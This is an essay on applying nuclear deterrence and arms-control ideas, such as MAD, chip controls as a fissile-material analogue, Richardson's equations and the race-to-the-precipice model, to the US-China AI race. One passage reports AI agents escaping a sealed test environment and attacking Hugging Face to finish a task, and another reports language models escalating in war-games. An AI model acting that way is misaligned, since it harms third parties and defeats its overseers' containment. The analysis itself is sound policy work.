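# Nuclear deterrence and arms-control concepts applied to the AI race

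## Background: nuclear stability and the AI race

Nuclear deterrence is the practice of dissuading an enemy from attacking by threatening to use nuclear weapons. Nuclear arms control is the set of agreements and habits that rival nuclear powers have used to try to keep that threat from ending in war. Both took shape between the United States and the Soviet Union after 1945. In the 2020s, strategists, AI researchers and officials began to apply ideas from both to the race to build the most advanced AI, chiefly between the United States and China and their companies. Some of them fear that one side will seize a dominant position, while others fear that a hurried race will produce an AI that nobody can control. Choosing among the borrowed ideas requires knowing what problem each one originally solved.

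### From monopoly to mutual vulnerability

The United States was the only nuclear power from July 1945 until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. The monopoly did not let the United States dictate terms to the Soviet Union, which tightened its hold on Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin during those years. By the mid-1950s both countries had thermonuclear weapons, hundreds of times more powerful than the Hiroshima bomb. By about 1960 both also had missiles that could carry these weapons between continents in half an hour, and neither government could protect its cities any longer.

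In 1946 the American strategist Bernard Brodie wrote that the military had until then existed to win wars, but "From now on its chief purpose must be to avert them." The economist Thomas Schelling did most to turn this thought into a theory. In *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, an essay on Schelling, the historian Francis Gavin (2026) describes the theory's central idea as mutual vulnerability. Two nuclear rivals are safest when neither can destroy the other's weapons by attacking first, because the victim can then always retaliate with more damage than any gain would justify.

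Nuclear stability depends on second-strike capability, meaning forces that can survive a first attack and retaliate. Bombers parked on an open airfield do not provide it, since a surprise raid could destroy them on the ground. Missiles in hardened silos are more likely to survive, and missiles on submarines that the enemy cannot find are the most likely to. When both sides have such forces, each can destroy the other even after being struck first, a condition called mutual assured destruction (MAD).

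Strategists disagreed about how easily two states could reach this condition and stay in it. Brodie's followers thought that a few survivable bombs were enough. Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, thought the balance was precarious. In his essay "The Delicate Balance of Terror", which Air & Space Forces Magazine reprints, he warned that deterrence in the 1960s was "neither assured nor impossible" and would take constant work.

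### The strategists' vocabulary

The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, draws on the political scientists John Mearsheimer and Michael Mazarr to distinguish two kinds of deterrence. In deterrence by punishment, a state threatens to retaliate afterwards, for example with submarines able to destroy the attacker's cities. Deterrence by denial means making the act unlikely to succeed. The usual nuclear example is missile defence, from the Soviet Galosh system of the 1960s to the "Golden Dome" that President Trump announced in January 2025.

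Crisis stability is the condition in which neither side gains by striking first during a crisis. Its absence is dangerous even between governments that want peace. Jervis explains in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* that if a first strike brings a large advantage and war looks likely, a peaceful state may rationally attack because it expects to be attacked otherwise. Some arithmetic shows how much the design of the weapons matters. Suppose each side has 100 missiles in silos, and one warhead has an 80 per cent chance of destroying the silo it targets.

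- With one warhead on each missile, an attacker that fires all 100 destroys about 80 enemy missiles. It then has none left, and its victim has 20.
- With ten warheads on each missile, the attacker fires only 20 missiles and sends two warheads at every silo. Each silo has a 4 per cent chance of surviving both, so about four survive. The attacker still has 80 missiles with 800 warheads, against four missiles with 40.

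Both cases have the same number of missiles, but in the ten-warhead case whoever fires first gains a large advantage, and each side knows the other can work this out. Submarines at sea remove that advantage, which makes it safe to wait. Schelling's 1960 article *Meteors, Mischief, and War* addresses how a force that can survive an attack does not have to respond to a false alarm immediately.

Arms-race stability is the condition in which neither side gains from a sudden peacetime build-up. The Soviet missile defence Galosh disturbed this stability because it might stop some of the American missiles that survived a Soviet first strike. That gave American planners a reason to build more warheads, which in turn alarmed Moscow. Jervis treats such exchanges as cases of the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe and provoke a response.

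First attacks can be preemptive or preventive, and the two need different remedies. A preemptive attack is meant to forestall one that the attacker believes is imminent. The Berlin crisis of 1961 shows the temptation to preempt. Schelling advised President Kennedy that any nuclear use should signal resolve, even by a limited strike on Soviet territory. Gavin points out that Moscow might have read such a strike as the start of general war, and that a president who foresaw this would have had strong reasons to strike first and massively. A preventive attack aims to stop a rival from growing stronger later. The war with Iran, which began with American and Israeli air strikes on 28 February 2026, is a recent example. Trump said its aim was to keep Iran from developing a nuclear weapon, according to WTOP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026),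 an Associated Press report. Survivable weapons reduce a state's fear of an imminent strike but do little to ease its fear of a rival's future strength.

### What arms control was for

Before 1960, most people who cared about disarmament saw it as the opposite of military policy. Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin rejected this view in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). They argued that enemies have common interests in military matters, since both can lose a war that neither wanted. They gave arms control three aims: to make war less likely, to limit its scope and violence if it comes, and to lower the political and economic cost of preparing for it. None of these aims necessarily requires fewer weapons. In a paper first published in *Dædalus* in 1960, Schelling (2005) wrote of military "collaboration with potential enemies", and some of the measures he had in mind would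 have left arsenals as large as before.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 reflects this reasoning most clearly. It restricted missile defences, leaving both populations exposed, because the two governments wanted to keep each side's retaliation certain and remove the motive for building more missiles to overwhelm the other's defences. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced a companion agreement that froze the number of missile launchers, and the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaties (START) later cut deployed forces.

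| Agreement | Signed | Main limits on each side | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty | 1972 | Two missile-defence sites, later one | US withdrew in 2002 |
| SALT I interim agreement | 1972 | Ballistic-missile launchers frozen at about existing numbers | Lapsed in 1977; both sides went on observing it |
| SALT II | 1979 | 2,400 missile launchers and bombers, falling to 2,250 | US never ratified it |
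| START I | 1991 | 6,000 warheads under the treaty's counting rules; 1,600 missiles and bombers | Expired in 2009 |
| START II | 1993 | 3,000 to 3,500 warheads; no land-based missiles with several warheads | Never took effect |
| Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty | 2002 | 1,700 to 2,200 deployed warheads | New START replaced it in 2011 |
| New START | 2010 | 1,550 deployed warheads; 700 deployed missiles and bombers; 800 launchers and bombers in all | Expired in February 2026 |

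The SALT I freeze limited launchers but not warheads, so both sides kept fitting several warheads to each missile, and the ten-warhead problem grew worse under the agreement. START II would have banned land-based missiles with multiple warheads. The two sides' motives were not purely cooperative. The encyclopedia entry *Arms Control and Arms Race* notes that in 1972 each also wanted to restrain the other as much as possible.

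Scholars disagree about how much credit stability theory deserves for the absence of nuclear war. Gavin grants that many people think arms-control treaties reduced the risk and made the rivalry more predictable, but he doubts the historical assumptions behind them. The theorists feared surprise attack, accidental war and arms races, and took Pearl Harbor and July 1914 as warnings. Yet American leaders knew for months before Pearl Harbor that their demands made war with Japan likely, and most historians now attribute the outbreak of war in 1914 more to deliberate political choices than to mobilisation timetables. A long official study based on classified documents largely ruled out arms racing as the explanation for the weapons the United States and the Soviet Union built. Gavin also finds it puzzling that the superpowers needed treaties to protect mutual vulnerability if it comes easily.

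Deterrence is also harder to extend to allies. When both homelands are secure against a first strike, a threat to start an all-out war over anything smaller, such as an attack on an ally, loses its force, and a rival may feel free to press at lower levels. Jervis discusses this problem, which the political scientist Glenn Snyder named the "stability-instability paradox". He answers that lower-level fighting can slip out of control, so it still carries some fear of nuclear war. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a local Soviet officer shot down an American U-2 spy plane against Moscow's wishes, and the incident helped convince Kennedy that he could not let the crisis run on. Deterrence of this kind depends on the same risk of accident that arms control aims to reduce. Schelling recommended both, and Gavin thinks that nobody has resolved the conflict since.

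### The AI race

The main competitors in the AI race are companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI in China. The US and Chinese governments buy these companies' systems and compete for compute, the specialised chips and processing power needed to train and run AI models. The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced chips to China since 2022. AI is also dual use, meaning it has both civilian and military applications, and the same general-purpose model may write commercial software and help plan a cyberattack.

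The AI race looks like more than ordinary commercial rivalry because the prize is superintelligence, AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. People who expect superintelligence to be decisive usually base their argument on intelligence recursion, fully autonomous AI research and development in which AI systems design their successors. If one country reaches this point six months before its rival, and its research then runs ten times as fast, it will have done five years' worth of research at the old pace by the time the rival gets there. If better AI also speeds up the next round of research, the gap keeps widening. *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027*, two widely read essays, examine how a small lead could become decisive in this way.

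Submarine detection is the clearest example of what the leader could do with the gap. In *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that by 2030 AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster, fitting a century of progress into the 2030s. Before the last of the twelve planned US Columbia-class missile submarines first deployed, the science would be fifty years beyond where it would otherwise have been when that boat retired. If the new sensors could find submarines, the most secure part of the second strike would be gone. The tenfold figure is an assumption, and the paper explains the mechanism but leaves open how likely it is. The paper comes from OpenAI, which has a stake in how governments see its technology.

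Sceptics focus on how armed forces adopt a new capability after it is invented. Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that armed forces gain an advantage more often by working a new capability into training, doctrine and routine than by inventing it, and that they do so slowly. Several security experts interviewed by Pruet and colleagues made similar points. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, compared an armed force that cannot absorb AI to a guest at a feast whose "jaw is wired shut". If absorption takes five years and the rival is one year behind, the rival may catch up before the lead becomes useful. A leader would also need a large enough advantage to neutralise a nuclear-armed rival's ability to retaliate, which is much harder than building a better model.

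The disagreement is about whether recursive self-improvement would widen a lead faster than institutions and imitators close it. Past military innovations support those who doubt that a lead would be decisive, but humans had to absorb all of those innovations, and believers in a decisive lead can reply that a superintelligence would do much of that work itself. Nobody has evidence on this yet, and none of the people whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed claimed to be able to predict the outcome.

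Governments may still act on the possibility, and the race links two dangers. One is domination by a rival that reaches superintelligence first. The other is loss of control, in which an AI pursues goals its makers did not intend and they cannot stop it. A company or state that pauses to test its systems reduces the danger of losing control of them but gives its rival time. The more each side fears the other's victory, the less time it feels able to spend on testing. Daryl Kimball, in the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), cites a July 2026 warning from leading technologists that they might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then go "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), the most discussed of the nuclear-inspired responses, is meant to address both dangers by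 having states threaten to sabotage a rival's bid for dominance.

### Nuclear arms control in late 2026

Nuclear arms control, the model that AI strategists are borrowing from, is itself in poor condition. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor. Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026) compares its limits with those of earlier treaties. President Putin had offered to keep observing the central limits while the two sides talked, but Trump declined. Days after the expiry, Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. If the deal existed, there was little sign of it by October, when the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Садитесь, тройка!* described Moscow and Washington as having no treaties limiting their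 arsenals, no tacit understandings and no negotiations for the first time since the 1970s. A 1971 agreement on reducing the risk of accidental nuclear war remains in force, but it does not limit either country's arsenal.

Kimball blames Trump for letting the treaty lapse without attempting a follow-on. Perry World House stresses Russia's war in Ukraine and American worry about China. China is surely the harder problem, since it will outlast any one president. *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* (Ozimek, 2026) reports that the Pentagon expects China to have 1,000 warheads by 2030. Washington wants Beijing included in the next agreement, but Beijing refuses to discuss three-way cuts because, it says, its arsenal is far smaller. The United States and Russia did hold about nine in ten of the 12,241 warheads that the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute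 counted in January 2025, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026).

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has been in force since 1970. Under it, most states forgo nuclear weapons, and the recognised nuclear powers promise to work towards disarmament. Its 191 parties met in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026 to review it, but failed to agree on a final document for the third review in a row; the last agreed text dates from 2010 (Jiji Press, *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document*, 2026). The United States and Iran fought over Iran's nuclear programme throughout the conference. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, sees a pattern, since single regional disputes also prevented agreement in 2015 and 2022. In 2026 the negotiators had already cut the draft's call for the United States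 and Russia to begin talks on a successor to New START, but the parties still could not agree.

On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. They repeated Reagan and Gorbachev's 1985 statement that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. Their declaration contained no timetable and no plan for arms-control talks, according to *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), a Reuters report in the Korea Times. In the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), Kimball called the result "useful but woefully insufficient" and noted that the five recognised nuclear powers have held a formal dialogue since 2010 without tangible results on arms control.

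Trump also said in Shenzhen that he and Xi agreed that guardrails for AI were good. Perry World House sees more diplomatic momentum on AI than on nuclear arms control. Its researchers hope to use interest in managing AI to revive cooperation on nuclear risks, beginning with areas where the two technologies overlap.

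## Testing whether a nuclear concept carries over to AI

People who compare AI with nuclear weapons draw opposite conclusions from the comparison. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, often points to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, as a model for overseeing AI. In 2024 a US congressional commission on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire advanced AI, according to War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset*. Someone choosing a policy therefore learns little from asking whether AI is "like" nuclear weapons, and does better to test one concept at a time.

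### The test

1. Name the concept narrowly, together with the job it did. "Arms control" is too broad. "Limiting missile defences so that each side's retaliation stays certain" is about the right size.
2. List the facts that let the concept do that job, and strike out any it could have done without.
3. Check each fact for AI, and note whether technology or policy determines it. Governments can change the facts that policy determines.
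4. Keep the concept if every fact holds. Adapt it if something else can do the work of a missing fact. Drop it if nothing can.

Most mistakes happen in listing the facts a nuclear concept depends on, because the striking features of nuclear technology are not always the ones that mattered. Radioactivity, for example, helps IAEA inspectors, but they also depend heavily on bookkeeping, seals and cameras, which would work on any object that is hard to make and easy to count.

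### AI chips and fissile material

Efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons depend on controlling fissile material, the highly enriched uranium or plutonium that a bomb needs. Producing it is the hardest part of a weapons programme. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kilograms of plutonium, as roughly enough for one bomb. Several writers want to control AI in the same way, through advanced chips. Under Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" plan, states that regulate their own AI developers would share in the benefits of AI, and the rest would lose access to key inputs. The concept to test is denying a capability by controlling the physical input it needs.

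| Fact | Fissile material | AI chips | Does it hold for AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarcity | Unusable in its natural state; states need enrichment plants or reactors to make it | Factories make millions of advanced chips a year | Partly |
| Few producers | Little more than a dozen states can make it | Nvidia dominates design, TSMC of Taiwan manufacturing, and ASML of the Netherlands the key machines | Yes, for now |
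| Detectability | Gives off radiation; inspectors can weigh and seal it | Gives off none; a crate of chips is easy to hide, a large data centre is not | Partly |
| Reuse | An explosion uses it up | The same chip trains one model after another for years | No |
| Rate of improvement | None | New chips and better training methods appear every year | No |
| What a given quantity yields | About one bomb per 25 kilograms | Depends on method, data and time; anyone holding the result can copy it | No |

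The small number of producers is the strongest point in favour of the comparison. Ownership is also concentrated. According to an article in Foreign Affairs, US firms control roughly 70 per cent of the world's AI compute and Chinese firms around 10 per cent. But buyers can get around chip controls in ways that don't work for uranium. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, cite a case in which Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips. They also cite a Reuters review of Chinese public tenders that found at least eleven organisations seeking restricted chips through cloud services. Uranium cannot be rented online, so controls designed for shipments do not cover this route. Dodge and Hochberg disclose that Claude 4.7, an AI model, largely wrote the section containing these cases, which is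 a reason to check them against the reporting it cites.

Reuse and improvement weaken the comparison more. Suppose two governments agree that a dangerous model takes 100,000 of today's chips running for 100 days, and each promises to stay below that number of chips. A government with 10,000 chips can do the same computation in 1,000 days. Now suppose that better methods halve the computation needed every year, and that chips double in speed every two years. After four years the same model needs a sixteenth of the computation and each new chip does four times the work, so about 1,560 new chips could train it in the original 100 days. These rates are assumptions, but any steady improvement would reduce the number of chips needed, whereas the physics behind the 25-kilogram figure has not changed since 1945.

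Training an AI model also differs from processing uranium in what it produces. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports that Girish Sastry and colleagues, who favour governing AI through compute, see this as a limit of the uranium comparison. Once a developer releases a model's weights, the numbers that store what the model learned in training, others can run the model without repeating that training, and controls on chips cannot undo the release.

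The concept needs to be adapted for AI. An AI chip is more like a centrifuge, the machine that enriches uranium, than like uranium itself, because chips and centrifuges both keep producing, and newer ones produce more. The 2015 Iran nuclear deal allowed for this by limiting Iran to 5,060 operating centrifuges of the oldest type and restricting work on better ones. An AI equivalent would have to drop the idea of a fixed safe quantity. It would limit total processing power, lower the limit as methods improve, and protect model weights separately. Even this version depends on few firms being able to make the chips, so governments would need to reassess whether the concept applies if Chinese manufacturers caught up.

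### How scholars use the comparison

Hatz, a political scientist at Uppsala University, searched for studies that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found 43. They fall into four groups: the early years of a transformative technology, international security, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation. The familiar objections in this literature are that AI is software, private firms lead its development, it changes fast, and people disagree about its danger, whereas the danger of nuclear weapons was visible after Hiroshima.

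Her main finding is that much of this work does not need AI and nuclear weapons to be alike. Nuclear strategy supplies a vocabulary, which helps even when it only makes a difference easier to state. MAIM borrows from MAD, though the threats are not the same. Nuclear history also supplies warnings. Under the Baruch Plan of 1946, the United States offered to put atomic energy under international control, but the Soviet Union saw this as a way to lock in American dominance and refused. One of the reviewed studies concludes that the side that is behind will not accept an AI agreement that freezes its rival's lead. The philosopher Toby Ord takes a different warning from the Soviet spies in the Manhattan Project. A developer that trusts secrecy to preserve its lead, and puts off safety work until just before it builds powerful AI, may find rivals close behind and have little time left for that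 work.

Hatz adds that the early proposals make bold ones thinkable today, since serious people once discussed giving up national control of the bomb. I think this benefit is mixed, because the Manhattan Project makes a crash programme thinkable in the same way. *Today's AI Threat*, from Stanford University's security centre, CISAC, includes a warning that equating AI with nuclear attack may revive the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race dangerous.

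Her conclusion that the comparison's scholarly usefulness is "clear" deserves somewhat less weight because she counted only studies that drew on the nuclear case and made recommendations for AI. That leaves out most people who examined the comparison and gave up on it. The review is better evidence of how scholars use nuclear history than of how often it helps. Most of the scholars she included still reject the label "arms race" for AI competition as a whole, since AI is not a weapon, though they accept it for military uses.

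### The dispute over borrowing

The best argument for borrowing nuclear concepts is that there is no comparable body of thought on rivals who can destroy each other and know it. The ideas of Schelling, Wohlstetter and Jervis went through decades of criticism, and governments acted on some of them. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, call nuclear policy a "satisfactory template" for AI arms control. They choose it because the stakes are comparable, because it has the longest record of hostile superpowers building verifiable agreements, and because AI researchers already know its basic ideas. Only the first two reasons bear on whether the concepts work. Fujimoto and Benz are writing about military AI, a narrower subject than the race to superintelligence. They also hold that current arms control is unprepared for frontier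 models, so their position is closer to adapting nuclear policy than to copying it.

Dodge and Hochberg, writing for the National Institute for Public Policy, a Virginia think tank, accuse Washington and Beijing of a "category error". They argue that both governments treat AI as a class of weapons that negotiators can count and cap, when it is a general-purpose capability and the real competition is over compute, factories, talent and energy. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* raises a similar objection, and contributors to Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) also consider traditional arms control a poor fit.

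The objection holds against any plan to count AI systems as if they were warheads. It is much weaker against controls on inputs, which Dodge and Hochberg recommend. They want the United States and its allies to deny China chips, tools, cloud access and expertise, much as nuclear suppliers have withheld sensitive equipment since the 1970s. If officials can trace chips well enough to keep them out of China, some of the same tracing could support an agreement. They would probably answer that export controls need only allies' consent, while inspections need China's, and they expect Beijing to cheat. That argument is about China and would apply to a nuclear treaty too.

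The nuclear record is also open to challenge. In *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023), Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison describe eight decades without nuclear war and only nine nuclear-armed states as one of America's most significant achievements. A September 2026 article in Foreign Affairs, which the Azerbaijani site Minval carried in Russian and Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA* summarised in Romanian, gives a much less flattering history. South Korea and Taiwan abandoned their weapons programmes under heavy American pressure, which combined security guarantees with the threat of losing military support. Israel bombed the Iraqi and Syrian programmes. Sweden and Switzerland gave up theirs largely because of cost, and Argentina and Brazil did so after they became democracies. India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea wanted the bomb badly enough to get it. Luck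 also mattered, as a Soviet submarine came close to using a nuclear torpedo during the Cuban missile crisis.

Treaties and inspectors may still have mattered, since some governments might have tried harder to get nuclear weapons without them. But this history changes which facts the test has to cover. Someone proposing a non-proliferation treaty for AI has to ask who would supply the pressure and the guarantees, and what a state would receive for giving up the most capable models. An IAEA for AI without these would copy the part of the nuclear system that was least effective on its own.

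The Foreign Affairs article also stresses that states built nuclear weapons and still control them, whereas private companies build AI for profit. Daalder, in *We Don't Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?*, draws on the same contrast to argue that governments should control AI as they control nuclear technology. Both can be right, because policy determines who owns a technology. Congress made fissile material a government monopoly in 1946 and allowed private ownership only in 1964. Private ownership of AI is a reason not to copy nuclear agreements now, but a government could change it. LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, argue that governing AI at home is more urgent than international frameworks. The ownership problem supports their argument, because a government that cannot direct its own companies has little to offer a rival.

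Custody is harder to legislate for AI than for nuclear weapons. The procedures armed forces use to guard warheads still help against thieves, but they include no measures for stopping a system that tries to escape. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of a supposedly sealed test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face to complete their task. War on the Rocks cites the incident to show how much harder advanced AI is to control than a nuclear weapon.

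### Concepts and skills

Nuclear specialists can be useful even where nuclear concepts fail, because much of what they know is practical. Chris McGuire, for example, was the State Department's lead expert on US-Russian nuclear arms control before he turned to chip policy. He and Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms-control official, discuss the move in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*.

Arms-control negotiators know how to write limits that both sides can apply. The START I negotiators assigned each type of missile a set number of warheads, so inspectors did not have to open every missile. An AI agreement could assign each type of chip a processing rating in the same way.

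They also know how to design an inspection that settles one question and reveals little else. Fujimoto and Benz describe two Soviet missiles that looked identical from outside. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned one, the SS-20, and allowed the other, the SS-25. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons coming from the warheads, so nobody had to open the missile.

War-gaming, in which people act out an invented crisis to find where their plans fail, carries over easily to AI. Schelling ran such games for American officials during the Berlin crisis of 1961. Researchers have since used language models as players. In one experiment that Fujimoto and Benz report, all five models escalated, in some runs suddenly and unpredictably.

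Real crises are useful too. Kennedy did not retaliate at once when a U-2 was shot down over Cuba, which gave him time to consider whether Moscow had ordered the attack. A future president may likewise have to consider whether Beijing ordered a cyberattack by a Chinese AI agent.

Nuclear specialists usually lack knowledge of how developers train models, how models fail and how quickly any description of them goes out of date. Few have negotiated with a company that owns the technology under discussion. Fujimoto and Benz point out that nuclear verification uses physical measurements which trained experts can check against objective standards, while nobody can yet measure whether an AI system will turn out to be harmful, so they want AI researchers to take a leading role in arms-control research. Negotiators who have spent their careers counting launchers may also focus too much on what can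 be counted in AI.

### The missile gap

Experts with all these skills have still misjudged a race. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, American intelligence projected that it could have 500 intercontinental missiles within a few years. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the fear by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages, and Kennedy campaigned on the "missile gap" in 1960. In September 1961, the intelligence agencies used satellite photographs to cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, fewer than the United States had. The United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and the Soviet Union spent the rest of the decade catching up.

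The analysts had estimated what Soviet industry could build, but politicians treated the estimate as a forecast of what it would build. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles, gave some of the highest estimates. Both errors are easy to repeat with AI, where companies seeking public money or lighter regulation benefit if the rival looks close. The choice of measure also matters. Kluth writes in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors* that Trump believes the United States is ahead "by a nose", yet measured by compute, American firms lead by about seven to one.

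Rivals can also be further ahead than they look. In July 1949 the CIA thought the most likely date for the first Soviet atomic bomb was mid-1953, but the Soviet Union tested one the following month. A leader who hears that China is about to overtake the United States, or that it has no chance of doing so, should ask what the speaker is measuring, how old the figures are and who gains if people believe the claim.

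## Modelling the race: from Richardson's equations to the race to the precipice

Estimates of a rival's strength matter because governments react to them. Lewis Fry Richardson (1881–1953), an English physicist and pioneer of weather forecasting, described the reaction with two equations. Later scholars built models in which governments choose their moves, and since 2013 some of these have dealt with AI. Such models are useful for showing which facts make a race dangerous, but they are a poor guide to what Washington or Beijing will do next. Some of their results conflict with the lessons of nuclear arms control.

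### Richardson's equations

Let x be one country's military spending and y its rival's. Richardson supposed that they change over time as follows:

- dx/dt = ky − ax + g
- dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here dx/dt is the rate at which the first country's spending rises or falls. The term ky is the threat, which makes the country arm faster as its rival spends more, and k measures how strongly it reacts. The term ax is the burden of existing forces, whose cost makes further spending less welcome. The constant g covers whatever would lead the country to arm even against an unarmed rival, such as an old grievance. For the second country, l, b and h correspond to k, a and g.

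Spending stops changing when both right-hand sides equal zero, which gives x = (bg + kh)/(ab − kl) and y = (ah + lg)/(ab − kl). To see whether the countries ever reach these levels, suppose the first adds one unit of arms. The rival eventually adds l/b units in response, and the first country then adds another kl/ab units. If ab is greater than kl, each round is smaller than the one before and the race settles. If kl is greater, each round is larger and spending grows without limit.

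Take a = b = 1 and g = h = 10. With k = l = 0.5, both countries settle at 20. Each would spend 10 if it ignored the other, so half of that spending is reaction. With k = l = 0.9, they settle at 100. With k = l = 1.2, kl is 1.44, which is above the limit of 1, and spending never settles. If both start from zero and time is measured in years, each spends about 320 after ten years and about 2,700 after twenty. A little extra suspicion therefore matters most when a race is already close to the limit.

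The constants g and h are the rates at which spending would start again if both countries scrapped every weapon. In the AI race these constants are probably large, since companies would build data centres for profit even if no foreign rival existed. An agreement that removed all fear between the United States and China would leave the profit motive in place.

Richardson tested his equations on the budgets of the rival European alliances before the First World War. The fit was close, but it rested on only four yearly changes, from 1909 to 1913. According to *Lewis F Richardson*, a blog post from the Peace Research Institute Oslo, the economist Ron Smith notes some evidence that such models describe Indian and Pakistani military spending well. The models may suit the superpowers less well, given the official American study's doubts about arms racing.

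Whether arms races lead to war is a separate question, and the evidence is mixed. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) reviews the research. Early studies found that wars broke out more often after rapid arming. A 1987 study found no such effect for short bursts of arming. A 1997 study found that most arms races raised the chance of conflict but that nuclear build-ups did not.

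The countries in Richardson's model react to current spending by a fixed rule. They cannot bluff, hide a programme, offer a deal or consider how the rival will respond. Richardson said the equations describe what people would do if they did not stop to think. The equations also model changes in the quantity of weapons, with the technology held fixed. The AI race is mainly a race to invent something first, and a country could win it while spending less than its rival.

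### The security dilemma as a game

Game theory adds choice to the model. Suppose two countries, A and B, must each decide whether to hold back their AI programmes until they have tested their systems or race ahead. The table gives A's payoffs, and B's are the mirror image. The last column includes an expected loss of 1.5 for each country if either or both race, because a hurried AI might escape control.

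| What happens | No shared danger | Shared expected loss of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A races, B restrains | 4 | 2.5 |
| Both restrain | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 0.5 |
| A restrains, B races | 1 | −0.5 |

The middle column is a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever B does, A does better by racing, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 2 when they could have had 3 if neither had raced. This can happen even if neither side is aggressive, which is the security dilemma in its harshest form. Because each side gains by breaking a promise not to race, promises help only if the game repeats and each side can punish a breach in the next round.

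The last column is a stag hunt, named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only together, while any one of them may slip away to catch a hare. A now prefers to restrain if B restrains (3 against 2.5), but still prefers to race if B races (0.5 against −0.5). Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, so the outcome depends on trust. With these payoffs, A should restrain if it thinks the chance that B will restrain is more than 1 divided by the shared loss. That threshold is two-thirds for a loss of 1.5 and one-third for a loss of 3.

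The difference affects policy. In a stag hunt, inspections and reassurance may be enough, because neither side wants to cheat if it believes the other will not. In a prisoner's dilemma, someone has to change the payoffs. According to Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2026), a 2025 RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon makes the same switch. In that model, restraint becomes stable once the harm from an AI that its makers cannot control exceeds the advantage of moving first. Leaders act on the harm they expect, so a president who thinks the danger is exaggerated is playing a prisoner's dilemma even if the danger is real.

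### The race to the precipice

Developers can also cut only some of their safety work. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, presents a four-part model of this choice.

- Each of n teams has a capability c, which is equally likely to be any number from 0 to μ (the Greek letter mu).
- Each team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety.
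- Safety costs speed, so a team's score is c − s. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.
- Success is worth 1 to the winner and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

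Suppose every team knows every other team's capability. The leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ and chooses safety s. To overtake, the runner-up must choose a safety level just below s − Δ, so overtaking is worth about s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The runner-up stays behind as long as s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing, so it chooses Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is more than 1.

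With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. The runner-up could overtake with safety just under 0.2, for an expected payoff of just under 0.2. Letting the leader win gives it 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.2, so it has no reason to try. Armstrong and colleagues give the same rule. Emery-Xu and colleagues recover it as a special case of their model and add that the runner-up does choose safety of 0.2. The leader stays at 0.4 because the runner-up is willing to go that low.

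Either a lead of 0.5 or enmity of 0.2 would make this race completely safe. With enmity at its maximum of 1, the chance of disaster rises to 80 per cent. A leader's caution is therefore limited by how much the runner-up hates to lose, which the leader can influence through its own behaviour.

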